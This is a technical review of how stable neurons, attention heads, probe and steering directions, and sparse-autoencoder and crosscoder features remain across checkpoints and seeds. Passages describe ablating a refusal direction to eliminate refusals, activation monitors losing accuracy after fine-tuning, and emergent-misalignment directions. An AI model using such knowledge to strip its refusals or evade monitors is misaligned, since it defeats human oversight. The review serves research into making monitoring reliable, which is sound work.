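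These counts are not comparable with the earlier percentages, because mutual nearest neighbours can be weakly correlated. Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with superposition. In their model, the most important concepts get their own neurons, which recur across networks, while the other concepts share neurons in mixtures that differ between networks.

### Whether universal neurons stay universal

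Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search at three checkpoints of five GPT-2 Small models, using 5 million tokens. They compared one reference model with each of the other four separately. The share of universal neurons depended strongly on the threshold, but rose during training at all three:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
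|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the layers before the middle. If the universal neurons at each checkpoint were picked independently at random, only about 6% would persist.

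However, it shows only that a neuron kept having some close counterpart in another model. A neuron that matched a comma detector at 100,000 steps and a digit detector at 300,000 would count as persistent, while one whose excess correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as lost. A direct test would correlate each neuron with its own earlier activations, which requires no matching because each neuron keeps its label between checkpoints.

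Nandan and colleagues also set groups of neurons to zero. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, but they report that zeroing all the others had very little effect. The second finding needs replication, since the others make up about 95% of the neurons and it would be surprising if a language model barely used them.

### Attention heads across retrained models

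In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained transformers in 26 configurations. They used 50 random seeds for each of the smaller configurations, which had 2, 4 or 8 layers, and five seeds for each of the two largest, which were the size of GPT-2 Small.

One study compared attention heads across models trained from different random seeds, using each head's attention pattern, the table of weights that the head assigns to earlier tokens. For each head, the study computed the cosine similarity between its pattern and that of every head in the same layer of another model, averaged each similarity over 100 prompts, and kept the highest average. A head's stability is the mean of these highest values over all the other models. Several heads may match the same partner, so the score does not establish a one-to-one correspondence.

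Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches in any layer, the scores rose slightly, and the best match for a middle-layer head was often in a neighbouring layer.

The value of 0.70 is hard to interpret because the study does not report what unrelated heads would score. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can only attend to itself, so any two patterns have a positive cosine. Take a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far and another that always attends to the first token. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine is

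$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n}{n}},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and took this as a sign that longer prompts reveal more differences between seeds. Some of the fall may simply come from this changing baseline.

The baseline also matters for their finding about weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. Adding weight decay made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and hardly affected how well the models predicted text. It may have led separate runs to learn more similar heads, but smaller weights can also spread attention more evenly, which would raise the cosine between unrelated heads as well. Comparing each head with deliberately mismatched ones would distinguish between these explanations.

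An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to but not what it copies from them, so even a perfect score would cover only part of what the head does. Bali and colleagues also tested each head's importance by ablating the heads one at a time. In later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions than more stable heads in the same layer, although the correlations were small and noisy.

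## Carrying a fixed direction from one checkpoint to another

The axes of the residual stream carry over through training and fine-tuning, so researchers who study a direction can often skip the search for its counterpart in another checkpoint. The simplest way to test whether a direction is stable is to take it from one checkpoint, apply it unchanged at another, and see whether it still works.

### Finding and reusing a direction

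The usual way to find a direction is a difference of means. Researchers record a layer's activations on inputs that have some property, such as harmful requests, and on inputs that lack it, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

Researchers can also train a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, and use its weight vector. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026), difference-of-means probes performed as well as or better than logistic regression probes when carried between different language models.

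To read a direction, researchers project an activation onto it by computing $h \cdot v/\|v\|$. To steer with it, they add it to the activations while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

Here $c$ sets the steering strength and $\mu$ is the average size of the steered model's activations at that layer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) includes $\mu$ because activation sizes vary a lot over pretraining, so an added vector of fixed size would have a stronger effect at some checkpoints than at others.

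A transfer test needs controls. Refitting the direction at the new checkpoint shows how well a direction found by the same method can work there. Steering with random directions of equal norm shows whether any push of that size would have had the same effect. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave in to a cue in the prompt at a rate of 0.18. Steering with a difference-of-means direction raised that rate to 0.87, while a random direction left it unchanged. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds controls that use directions from the wrong layer and from the wrong source model.

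### What the cosine can and cannot predict

Researchers also report the cosine between the old direction and the refitted one, but it is a poor substitute for testing the old direction. Suppose the activations for two classes form round Gaussian clouds whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. A probe's AUC is the probability that a random member of the first class scores higher than a random member of the second, so guessing gives 0.5. If training turns the direction between the centres by an angle $\theta$, the old probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation, and its AUC is

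$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 2$, the AUC is 0.92 before the turn, 0.89 after a turn of 30° and 0.76 after 60°.

Real clouds are rarely round. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 along the line between the centres but 10 along a perpendicular direction, and training rotates the whole arrangement by 18°. The cosine is 0.95, but the old probe now picks up some of the large variation. Its separation falls from 2 to

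$$\frac{2 \times 0.95}{\sqrt{0.95^2 + 10^2 \times 0.31^2}} \approx 0.58,$$

and its AUC falls to 0.66, although a refitted probe would still reach 0.92. If the perpendicular variation were very small instead, the old probe would lose almost nothing.

The cosine is an even poorer guide to effects. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, another direction had a cosine of about 0.7 with the effective one, but steering with it raised the rate of caving only to 0.28. Directions with a low cosine can also have similar effects. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors with directions learned by fine-tuning for the same task. On one task their cosines were 0.01 to 0.03, close to what random directions would give, yet the methods steered behaviour similarly on most tasks.

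Refitting also adds sampling error, so the direction can appear to change between checkpoints even if the model has not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares estimates from small samples with a reference direction from 500 examples, across 36 datasets. For most datasets, the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 examples and 0.95 with 150. Two independent estimates that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction have a cosine of only about 0.90 with each other. Using the same examples at both checkpoints should remove part of this error.

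### Probes after further training

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on text from a stronger model. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°. But on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, from starting values of 0.88 to 0.93.

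In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. This may be because part of the turn was towards directions in which the prompts hardly vary. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". These turned about as much as the safety direction, so the turning was not specific to safety.

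Even if a probe's AUC stays the same, a monitor with a fixed threshold can flag different requests, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. On a second set of prompts, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Applied to the reasoning models at the same threshold, they flagged 38% to 68%.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage. Duan trained probes on two chat models and tested them at six layers after various updates. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC, compared with 2% after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. Across all updates, losses this large occurred in 57% of tests for private information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a probe trained on XSTest. The two studies' results are thus consistent on the prompts they share, but Tsatsos's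 result may not extend to other concepts.

When an old probe fails at a later checkpoint, the information it detected may have moved or disappeared. In 42 cases, Duan retrained the probe at the new checkpoint, which recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also used unlabeled prompts to fit a matrix that maps new activations to old ones, then applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 degraded probes, where a probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70. Matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of activations did not help.

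These repairs show that the layer still contained the information, but not that the same component carried it. A matrix that predicts old activations from new ones can reconstruct a lost component from others that correlate with it, and a retrained probe can find the information somewhere else. Refitting at every checkpoint therefore tracks what a probe can decode, even if the model no longer relies on it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, refitted probes at 19 checkpoints of two language models. Simple token frequencies stayed highly decodable to the end of training, although the models' predictions were closest to those frequencies at step 128 or 256 of 143,000 and then moved away.

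Refusal shows that the information a direction carries and its effect on behaviour need not change together during fine-tuning. In many chat models, ablating the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts nearly eliminates refusals. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that this direction drifts throughout instruction tuning, fastest at the start. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports cosines from 0.18 to 1.00 between the direction in a small Llama model and those in its fine-tuned versions. Across the models it tested, a cosine near 1 did not guarantee that behaviour was preserved.

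Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three tasks in sequence and refitted the refusal direction after each. Mixing example refusals into the training data lowered Mistral's compliance with harmful requests by an average of 51 percentage points relative to the base model. Training it to match the base model's outputs instead lowered compliance by only 5 points, although this kept the direction closer to the original. After training with example refusals, Llama mostly continued to refuse even with its own refitted direction ablated. The direction that now separated the prompts no longer controlled refusal as the original had, so the change was more than a rotation of the old direction.

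### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are difference-of-means directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. They extracted each vector by prompting a model to show the trait and then its opposite. To measure how fine-tuning shifts a model's character, they checked how far its activations move along each vector.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor on this principle in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, from each of four models before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they averaged the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each direction. For each model, they used fine-tuning runs on four datasets to fit a function that predicts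 the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

On 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. This shows that the directions are useful for tracking change, but it is weaker evidence that they kept their meaning. The fitted function could work using any regular relation between movement along the directions and misalignment, even if the "honesty" direction no longer represented honesty. In two of the models, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics moved activations in the same overall direction as fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, but less far.

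Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested transfer over a much longer stretch of training. They looked for vectors for four traits at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, and used those they found to steer later versions. The earliest usable vectors, from 0.22% of the way through pretraining, still steered the finished chat model, though later vectors generally worked better. On a second model, Apertus-8B, most early vectors also transferred, but those for evil had almost no effect on the chat version.

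The earliest OLMo vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 (an angle of 73°) with their counterparts at the end of pretraining. This is still far above chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016. A unit-length early vector therefore has a part of length 0.3 along the final direction and a part of length 0.95 perpendicular to it. Either part could be responsible for the steering. Steering with only the perpendicular part would show whether the model has kept the same direction or can express the trait through several.

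### Directions shared by misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several such models fine-tuned from the same base model. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from another model also reduced that model's misalignment.

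*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) showed that the agreement between misalignment directions depends on the training data. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the medical direction had a cosine of −0.04 with one from insecure code. Rewriting the medical advice as code was enough to lower the cosine between the resulting direction and the original to 0.46. The medical and insecure-code directions were also not interchangeable. In the medical model, ablating its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

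Checkpoints whose directions are similar may also share the components that produce them. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked attention heads by how strongly each head moved activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the outputs of the top five heads to their base-model values reduced misaligned answers in the financial copy from 51% to 13%. Restoring random heads from the same layers did not reduce misaligned answers.

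The shared direction may also predate the fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted a subspace from a Qwen chat model by having it read the same answers after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a cautious one. Adding this subspace to the original model's activations produced up to 45% misaligned answers. Removing it throughout fine-tuning on harmful data lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Removing the extracted subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so the subspace may represent more than misalignment.

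Nadaf tested stability most directly by removing the old subspace from a model that had finished fine-tuning. This eliminated 36% of the misalignment, while removing a random subspace eliminated none. The old subspace therefore still had part of its effect at the new checkpoint. The rest of the misalignment might depend on directions that had rotated out of the subspace or on other components.

### Drift and chains of matches

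Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors at neighbouring checkpoints were similar throughout pretraining, even though the first and last were far apart. Small changes in a vector's direction can add up to a large one, and how quickly they do so depends on which way each change rotates the vector.

A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18.2°. If each step between checkpoints turns the direction by that much further in the same plane, five steps turn it by 91°, nearly orthogonal to the start. Ten steps turn it by 182°, so a probe from the first checkpoint would rank inputs in almost the reverse order.

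Now suppose that each step turns the direction towards a new axis $e_{k+1}$, perpendicular to everything before it:

$$v_{k+1} = 0.95\,v_k + 0.31\,e_{k+1}.$$

The new axis is orthogonal to $v_0$, so each step multiplies the cosine with $v_0$ by 0.95. After five steps, the cosine is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. If instead the direction never moves and the differences come only from independent refitting errors, the cosine is 0.95 between any two checkpoints, however far apart.

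| Steps from the start | Turns in one plane | Turns along fresh axes | Refitting noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | −1.00 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The adjacent cosines are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to tell which case we are in. They only limit the cosine between the first and last directions. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives the limits for two steps. If both adjacent cosines are 0.95, this cosine is within $0.95^2 \pm (1 - 0.95^2)$, or between 0.81 and 1. To guarantee a cosine of 0.9 after five steps, every adjacent cosine would have to be at least 0.996. Saving checkpoints more often raises the adjacent cosines without bringing the first and last directions any closer.

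Even if the direction at each checkpoint closely matches the direction at the next, the first and last directions may differ. Anyone who wants to keep using an old monitor should therefore test it directly on the latest checkpoint. The chain of matches can still show that the direction changed gradually rather than in one jump.

If researchers track a direction by choosing the most similar one at each new checkpoint, the concept it represents can change along the way. For example, in a plane with sentiment on one axis and topic on the other, five steps can turn a sentiment direction into a topic direction, even if each new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the previous one. Refitting the direction with the same labelled examples at every checkpoint keeps the concept fixed, but the component may change.

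Suppose component $a$ carries a concept at first, and training gradually replaces it with a perpendicular component $b$. If the strengths of $a$ and $b$ go from $(1, 0)$ through $(0.8, 0.2)$, $(0.6, 0.4)$, $(0.4, 0.6)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1)$, the refitted direction turns smoothly from one to the other. The cosine between the directions at adjacent checkpoints is always between 0.92 and 0.97, just as if a single component had rotated. To tell the two cases apart, researchers can look for inputs that activate $a$ without $b$ at an intermediate checkpoint. If one component has rotated, its activity along the two axes should always rise and fall together.

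## Matching features from separately trained dictionaries

A difference of means finds a direction only for a concept that researchers have already thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders find thousands of directions without labels. To track these directions across checkpoints, researchers often train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint and then match the features. But many of the features that two autoencoders learn can differ even when both are trained on the same checkpoint.

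### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

For an activation vector $h$, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ (the encoder) determines when the feature is active, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ (the decoder) is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training adjusts both matrices to make $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ small while keeping most of $z$ at zero. The original design uses ReLU for $\sigma$ and adds a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). The newer TopK design keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

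Feature numbering is arbitrary for the same reason as neuron numbering. The random initial weights determine which feature gets which number. They also influence which features the autoencoder learns, because the loss has many local minima.

### The matching procedure

Researchers usually compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other. They then pair the features, either one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm or by giving each feature its best match, and reject pairs with a cosine below a threshold, often 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to 46° but is well above chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two dictionaries and found that no pair reached the threshold.

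A feature's decoder direction shows what the feature adds but not when it is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025) therefore paired features twice in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, once by decoder and once by encoder. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Even when two dictionaries are identical, their encoders can activate different features on the same input. Suppose a dictionary contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and two features may be active at once. The vector $(2,1)$ is then both $2(1,0) + 1(0,1)$ and $1(1,0) + \sqrt2\,(1,1)/\sqrt2$. One encoder may produce the first solution and another the second. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries such an alternative encoder always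 exists, with the same reconstruction accuracy. Showing that two features respond the same way therefore requires comparing their activations on the same text.

### Two dictionaries of one checkpoint

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the initial weights differed. By the strict criterion, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, the share was 30%. Replacing one-to-one pairing with best matches made almost no difference.

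Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Training more autoencoders recovered some of the missing features, but with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other dictionary.

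### Subtracting the noise floor

Suppose that two dictionaries of a single checkpoint share 30% of their features, and dictionaries of two different checkpoints share 28%. Across the two checkpoints, 72% of features lack a match, but 70% would lack one even without any training between the checkpoints. That training accounts for only 2 of the 72 percentage points, or about 3% of the mismatch.

We can also estimate what share of features persisted. If a share $s$ persisted and each persisting feature finds a match with probability 0.30, the expected overlap is $0.30s$. Setting this equal to 0.28 gives $s = 0.93$. The estimate is sensitive to the floor. A floor of 0.35 would give $s = 0.80$, and a floor of 0.28 would give $s = 1$. Researchers therefore need several pairs of seeds to measure the floor. The estimate also assumes that features which rarely find a match persist as often as the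 others, which this comparison can't test.

The floor has to come from autoencoders with the same design and training budget as those in the checkpoint comparison. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls with larger dictionaries and larger $k$, and rises with longer training. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features at one layer of Pythia-70M had a match in both of two other dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found matches for fewer than 10% at the same layer of the same model with ordinary training. Part of this gap may come from dictionary size, since Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as large.

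Shared initial weights also raise the overlap. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports, at a stricter threshold of 0.9, an overlap of 0.20 between autoencoders with different seeds after 200 million activations, while two with the same initial weights but different data orders still had an overlap of 0.30. If the dictionaries of two checkpoints start from the same weights, the dictionaries that set the floor should too.

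In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. They paired features by the correlation of their activations, accepted correlations of at least 0.5, and counted unmatched features as births and deaths. In Pythia-160M, they found 51 features that persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after initialisation, compared with 2,408 active features at the end.

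The small number of persistent features does not show that most of the others disappeared. If each unchanged feature had a 30% chance of finding a match at each comparison, independently of the other comparisons, only 2.7% would match three times in a row. The match rate for unchanged features in this study might be higher or lower than 30%, because the study matched features by their activations instead of their directions and trained each autoencoder for only 4,000 steps.

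Stecher and colleagues found that the persistent features' activations at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with their final activations, but the decoder directions were nearly unrelated. Matching by direction would have classified many of these features as replaced, even though their responses had largely settled.

### When one feature becomes several

The number of features in a dictionary affects how finely it divides concepts. In feature splitting, a small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation where a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and brackets. In a related effect called absorption, a general feature for words that start with L may stop responding to "lion" because a more specific feature responds to that word instead.

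When a feature splits, it can look like one feature disappearing and several new ones appearing. Suppose the original direction is the average of $m$ perpendicular directions, one for each new feature. Its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. With a threshold of 0.7, the original feature barely matches the new ones after a two-way split and matches none of them after a three-way split.

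Using equally large dictionaries at both checkpoints does not rule this out, because autoencoders give more features to common topics. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in artificial data, the number of features for a topic grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4. Doubling the frequency of a rare topic would give it about 2.6 times as many features. If researchers trained one dictionary on general text and the other on chat transcripts, features could split even if the model had not changed, so they should use the same text for both.

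Researchers can check for a split by testing whether several features together reproduce the missing one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) ran this test on image models, using dictionaries of equal size trained with different seeds. For features with weak matches, a fitted combination of all the features in the other dictionary almost never reproduced the effect of ablating the original. It succeeded for at most 11 of the weakly matched pairs in each of three settings, which had 544 to 2,048 such pairs. Splitting therefore explains few of the missing counterparts there, though it may explain more when dictionaries differ in size.

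### Unstable features within stable subspaces

Features differ widely in how often they reappear across dictionaries, which an average overlap does not show. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but few features were close to this average. About 52% were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

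Gerasimov and colleagues used best matches for these counts. One-to-one pairing matched almost the same features. Of the features matched under either rule, 97.8% were matched under both.

These probabilities give each feature its own noise floor. Suppose researchers train three dictionaries on a later checkpoint and a feature is missing from all of them. If the model had not changed, the chance of this would be:

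| Reappearance probability at the earlier checkpoint | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| 0.75 | 0.016 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 |

A feature's disappearance is strong evidence of a change if the feature was stable, but almost no evidence if it was unstable. About one of the roughly 8,500 stable features could still go missing by chance. Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues used six statistics of a single dictionary to predict fairly well which features would reappear (AUC 0.87).

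The unstable features were rarer than the stable ones and more often responded to spelling, such as words containing "wr", than to phrases like "no longer". Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

Unstable features rarely reappeared, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space they spanned did. For example, one dictionary could cover a plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another covers the same plane with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild any vector in the plane from two active features. But the closest directions are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no feature has a match in the other dictionary.

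In GPT-2, the main directions of one seed's unstable features accounted for nearly as much of a second seed's unstable features as the second seed's own main directions did. An artificial example with 100 known features gave a similar result. Of these features, 80 pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

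However, the shared subspace in GPT-2 is large. The effective dimension of the unstable features was 59% to 65% of the full space (roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions), compared with about 80% for stable features. A random subspace of 460 dimensions would contain, on average, about 60% of the squared length of any direction. To claim that such a subspace persisted between checkpoints, researchers have to compare the overlap with both this baseline and the overlap between seeds.

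Lim and colleagues compared activations to test whether stable matches have a similar weakness, since a crowded subspace could contain a direction close to almost anything. The median correlation was 0.90 between matched features and at most 0.03 between a feature and its second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so these matches were similar in activation as well as direction.

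Matched features do not always have the same effect. Li ablated features and their one-to-one partners in two image models and compared the changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. In the worst setting, 41% of the pairs whose encoder and decoder cosine similarities both exceeded 0.7 still failed.

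### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared weights of the autoencoder. The share of usable features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the features died during training. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 features remained, so the number of shared features rose only from about 330 at most to about 600. They suspect much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary.

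*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) instead anchored the dictionary to the data by requiring each direction to be close to a weighted average of fixed points, which were the centres of clusters in the activations. The resulting dictionaries agreed more closely between runs, but *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traced the closer agreement to the initial weights. All the anchored dictionaries had started from the same cluster centres, so their decoders were identical before training.

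Brzozowski and Chung trained anchored dictionaries from different random starts. Over 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance between nearest directions fell from 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK dictionaries, it fell to 0.17. Ordinary dictionaries that started from the same cluster centres also agreed more closely than the anchored ones. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that agreement between runs is evidence of shared structure only if they start apart and converge.

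Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency, because explanations and circuits are hard to reproduce if the features change with every run. They report an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, after choosing the settings that gave the highest consistency. This average is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because it doesn't determine how many pairs pass a threshold. If half of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. The average cosine was 0.51 for the group of features that were active least often and 0.96 for the group active most often.

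### Artefacts or the wrong unit

Paulo and Belrose take the instability as evidence that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. Two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint describe the same network, so any difference between them must come from the autoencoders. Finding plausible explanations for the features does not refute their interpretation, because Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and still found features whose descriptions scored well.

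About half of the features from the trained network almost always reappeared across seeds, but few of those from the random network did. This is hard to explain if all features are artefacts. The case is stronger for the unstable features, though even these may be arbitrary directions within a subspace that is not itself arbitrary.

On the second reading, researchers should track the subspace and not expect its individual features to match. The artificial example shows that unstable features can arise this way, but as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model does. Tracking a subspace also supports weaker claims than matching individual features does. For example, a persistent subspace does not show that a monitor reading one of its unstable features still works. Researchers can test the monitor by running the old encoder on the new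 checkpoint, which requires no matching. Alternatively, they can fit one shared dictionary to both checkpoints from the start.

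## Fitting one shared dictionary to several checkpoints

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once, so there is no need to match features between dictionaries. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to follow features through the layers of a single model and to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

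### How a crosscoder works

Researchers run every checkpoint on the same text and record the activations of one layer. If $a^c(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$ on input $x$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c\,a^c(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^c(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^c f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^c.$$

Each checkpoint has its own encoder, but the crosscoder adds up their outputs before applying ReLU. A feature therefore has a single activation on each input, which all the checkpoints share. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, so feature $i$ has a separate direction $d_i^c$ at every checkpoint. Training minimises

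$$\sum_c \|a^c(x) - \hat a^c(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_c\|d_i^c\|.$$

The second term is the sparsity penalty. It includes the decoder norms because the crosscoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders.

Suppose a feature has the direction $(3, 0)$ at one checkpoint and $(0, 1)$ at a later one. When its activation is 2, it adds $(6, 0)$ to the first reconstruction, $(0, 2)$ to the second, and $2 \times (3 + 1)\lambda = 8\lambda$ to the loss. The direction vector has turned by 90° and is a third as long, but the feature is still the same dictionary entry.

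The penalty adds the norms of a feature's directions instead of joining the directions into one long vector and taking its norm. With two checkpoints, a shared feature with norm 1 at both adds 2 to the penalty per unit of activation, the same as two features that each have norm 1 at one checkpoint. With the long vector, the shared feature would add only $\sqrt2$, so the penalty would favor sharing. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the long-vector norm does not produce features exclusive to one model.

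### Reading the decoder norms

If a feature helps to reconstruct only one of two checkpoints, the penalty pushes its decoder norm at the other towards zero. Researchers summarise this with the relative decoder norm,

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{2}\|}{\|d_i^{1}\| + \|d_i^{2}\|}.$$

A feature with norms of 0.5 and 1.5 scores 0.75. Scores near 0 or 1 mean the feature is exclusive to one checkpoint, and scores near 0.5 mean both share it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the difference between the norms by the larger one and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The same feature scores 0.83 on that scale, so a cutoff chosen for one formula can't be reused for the other.

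Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with a million features to the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms formed three clear groups. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious interpretation.

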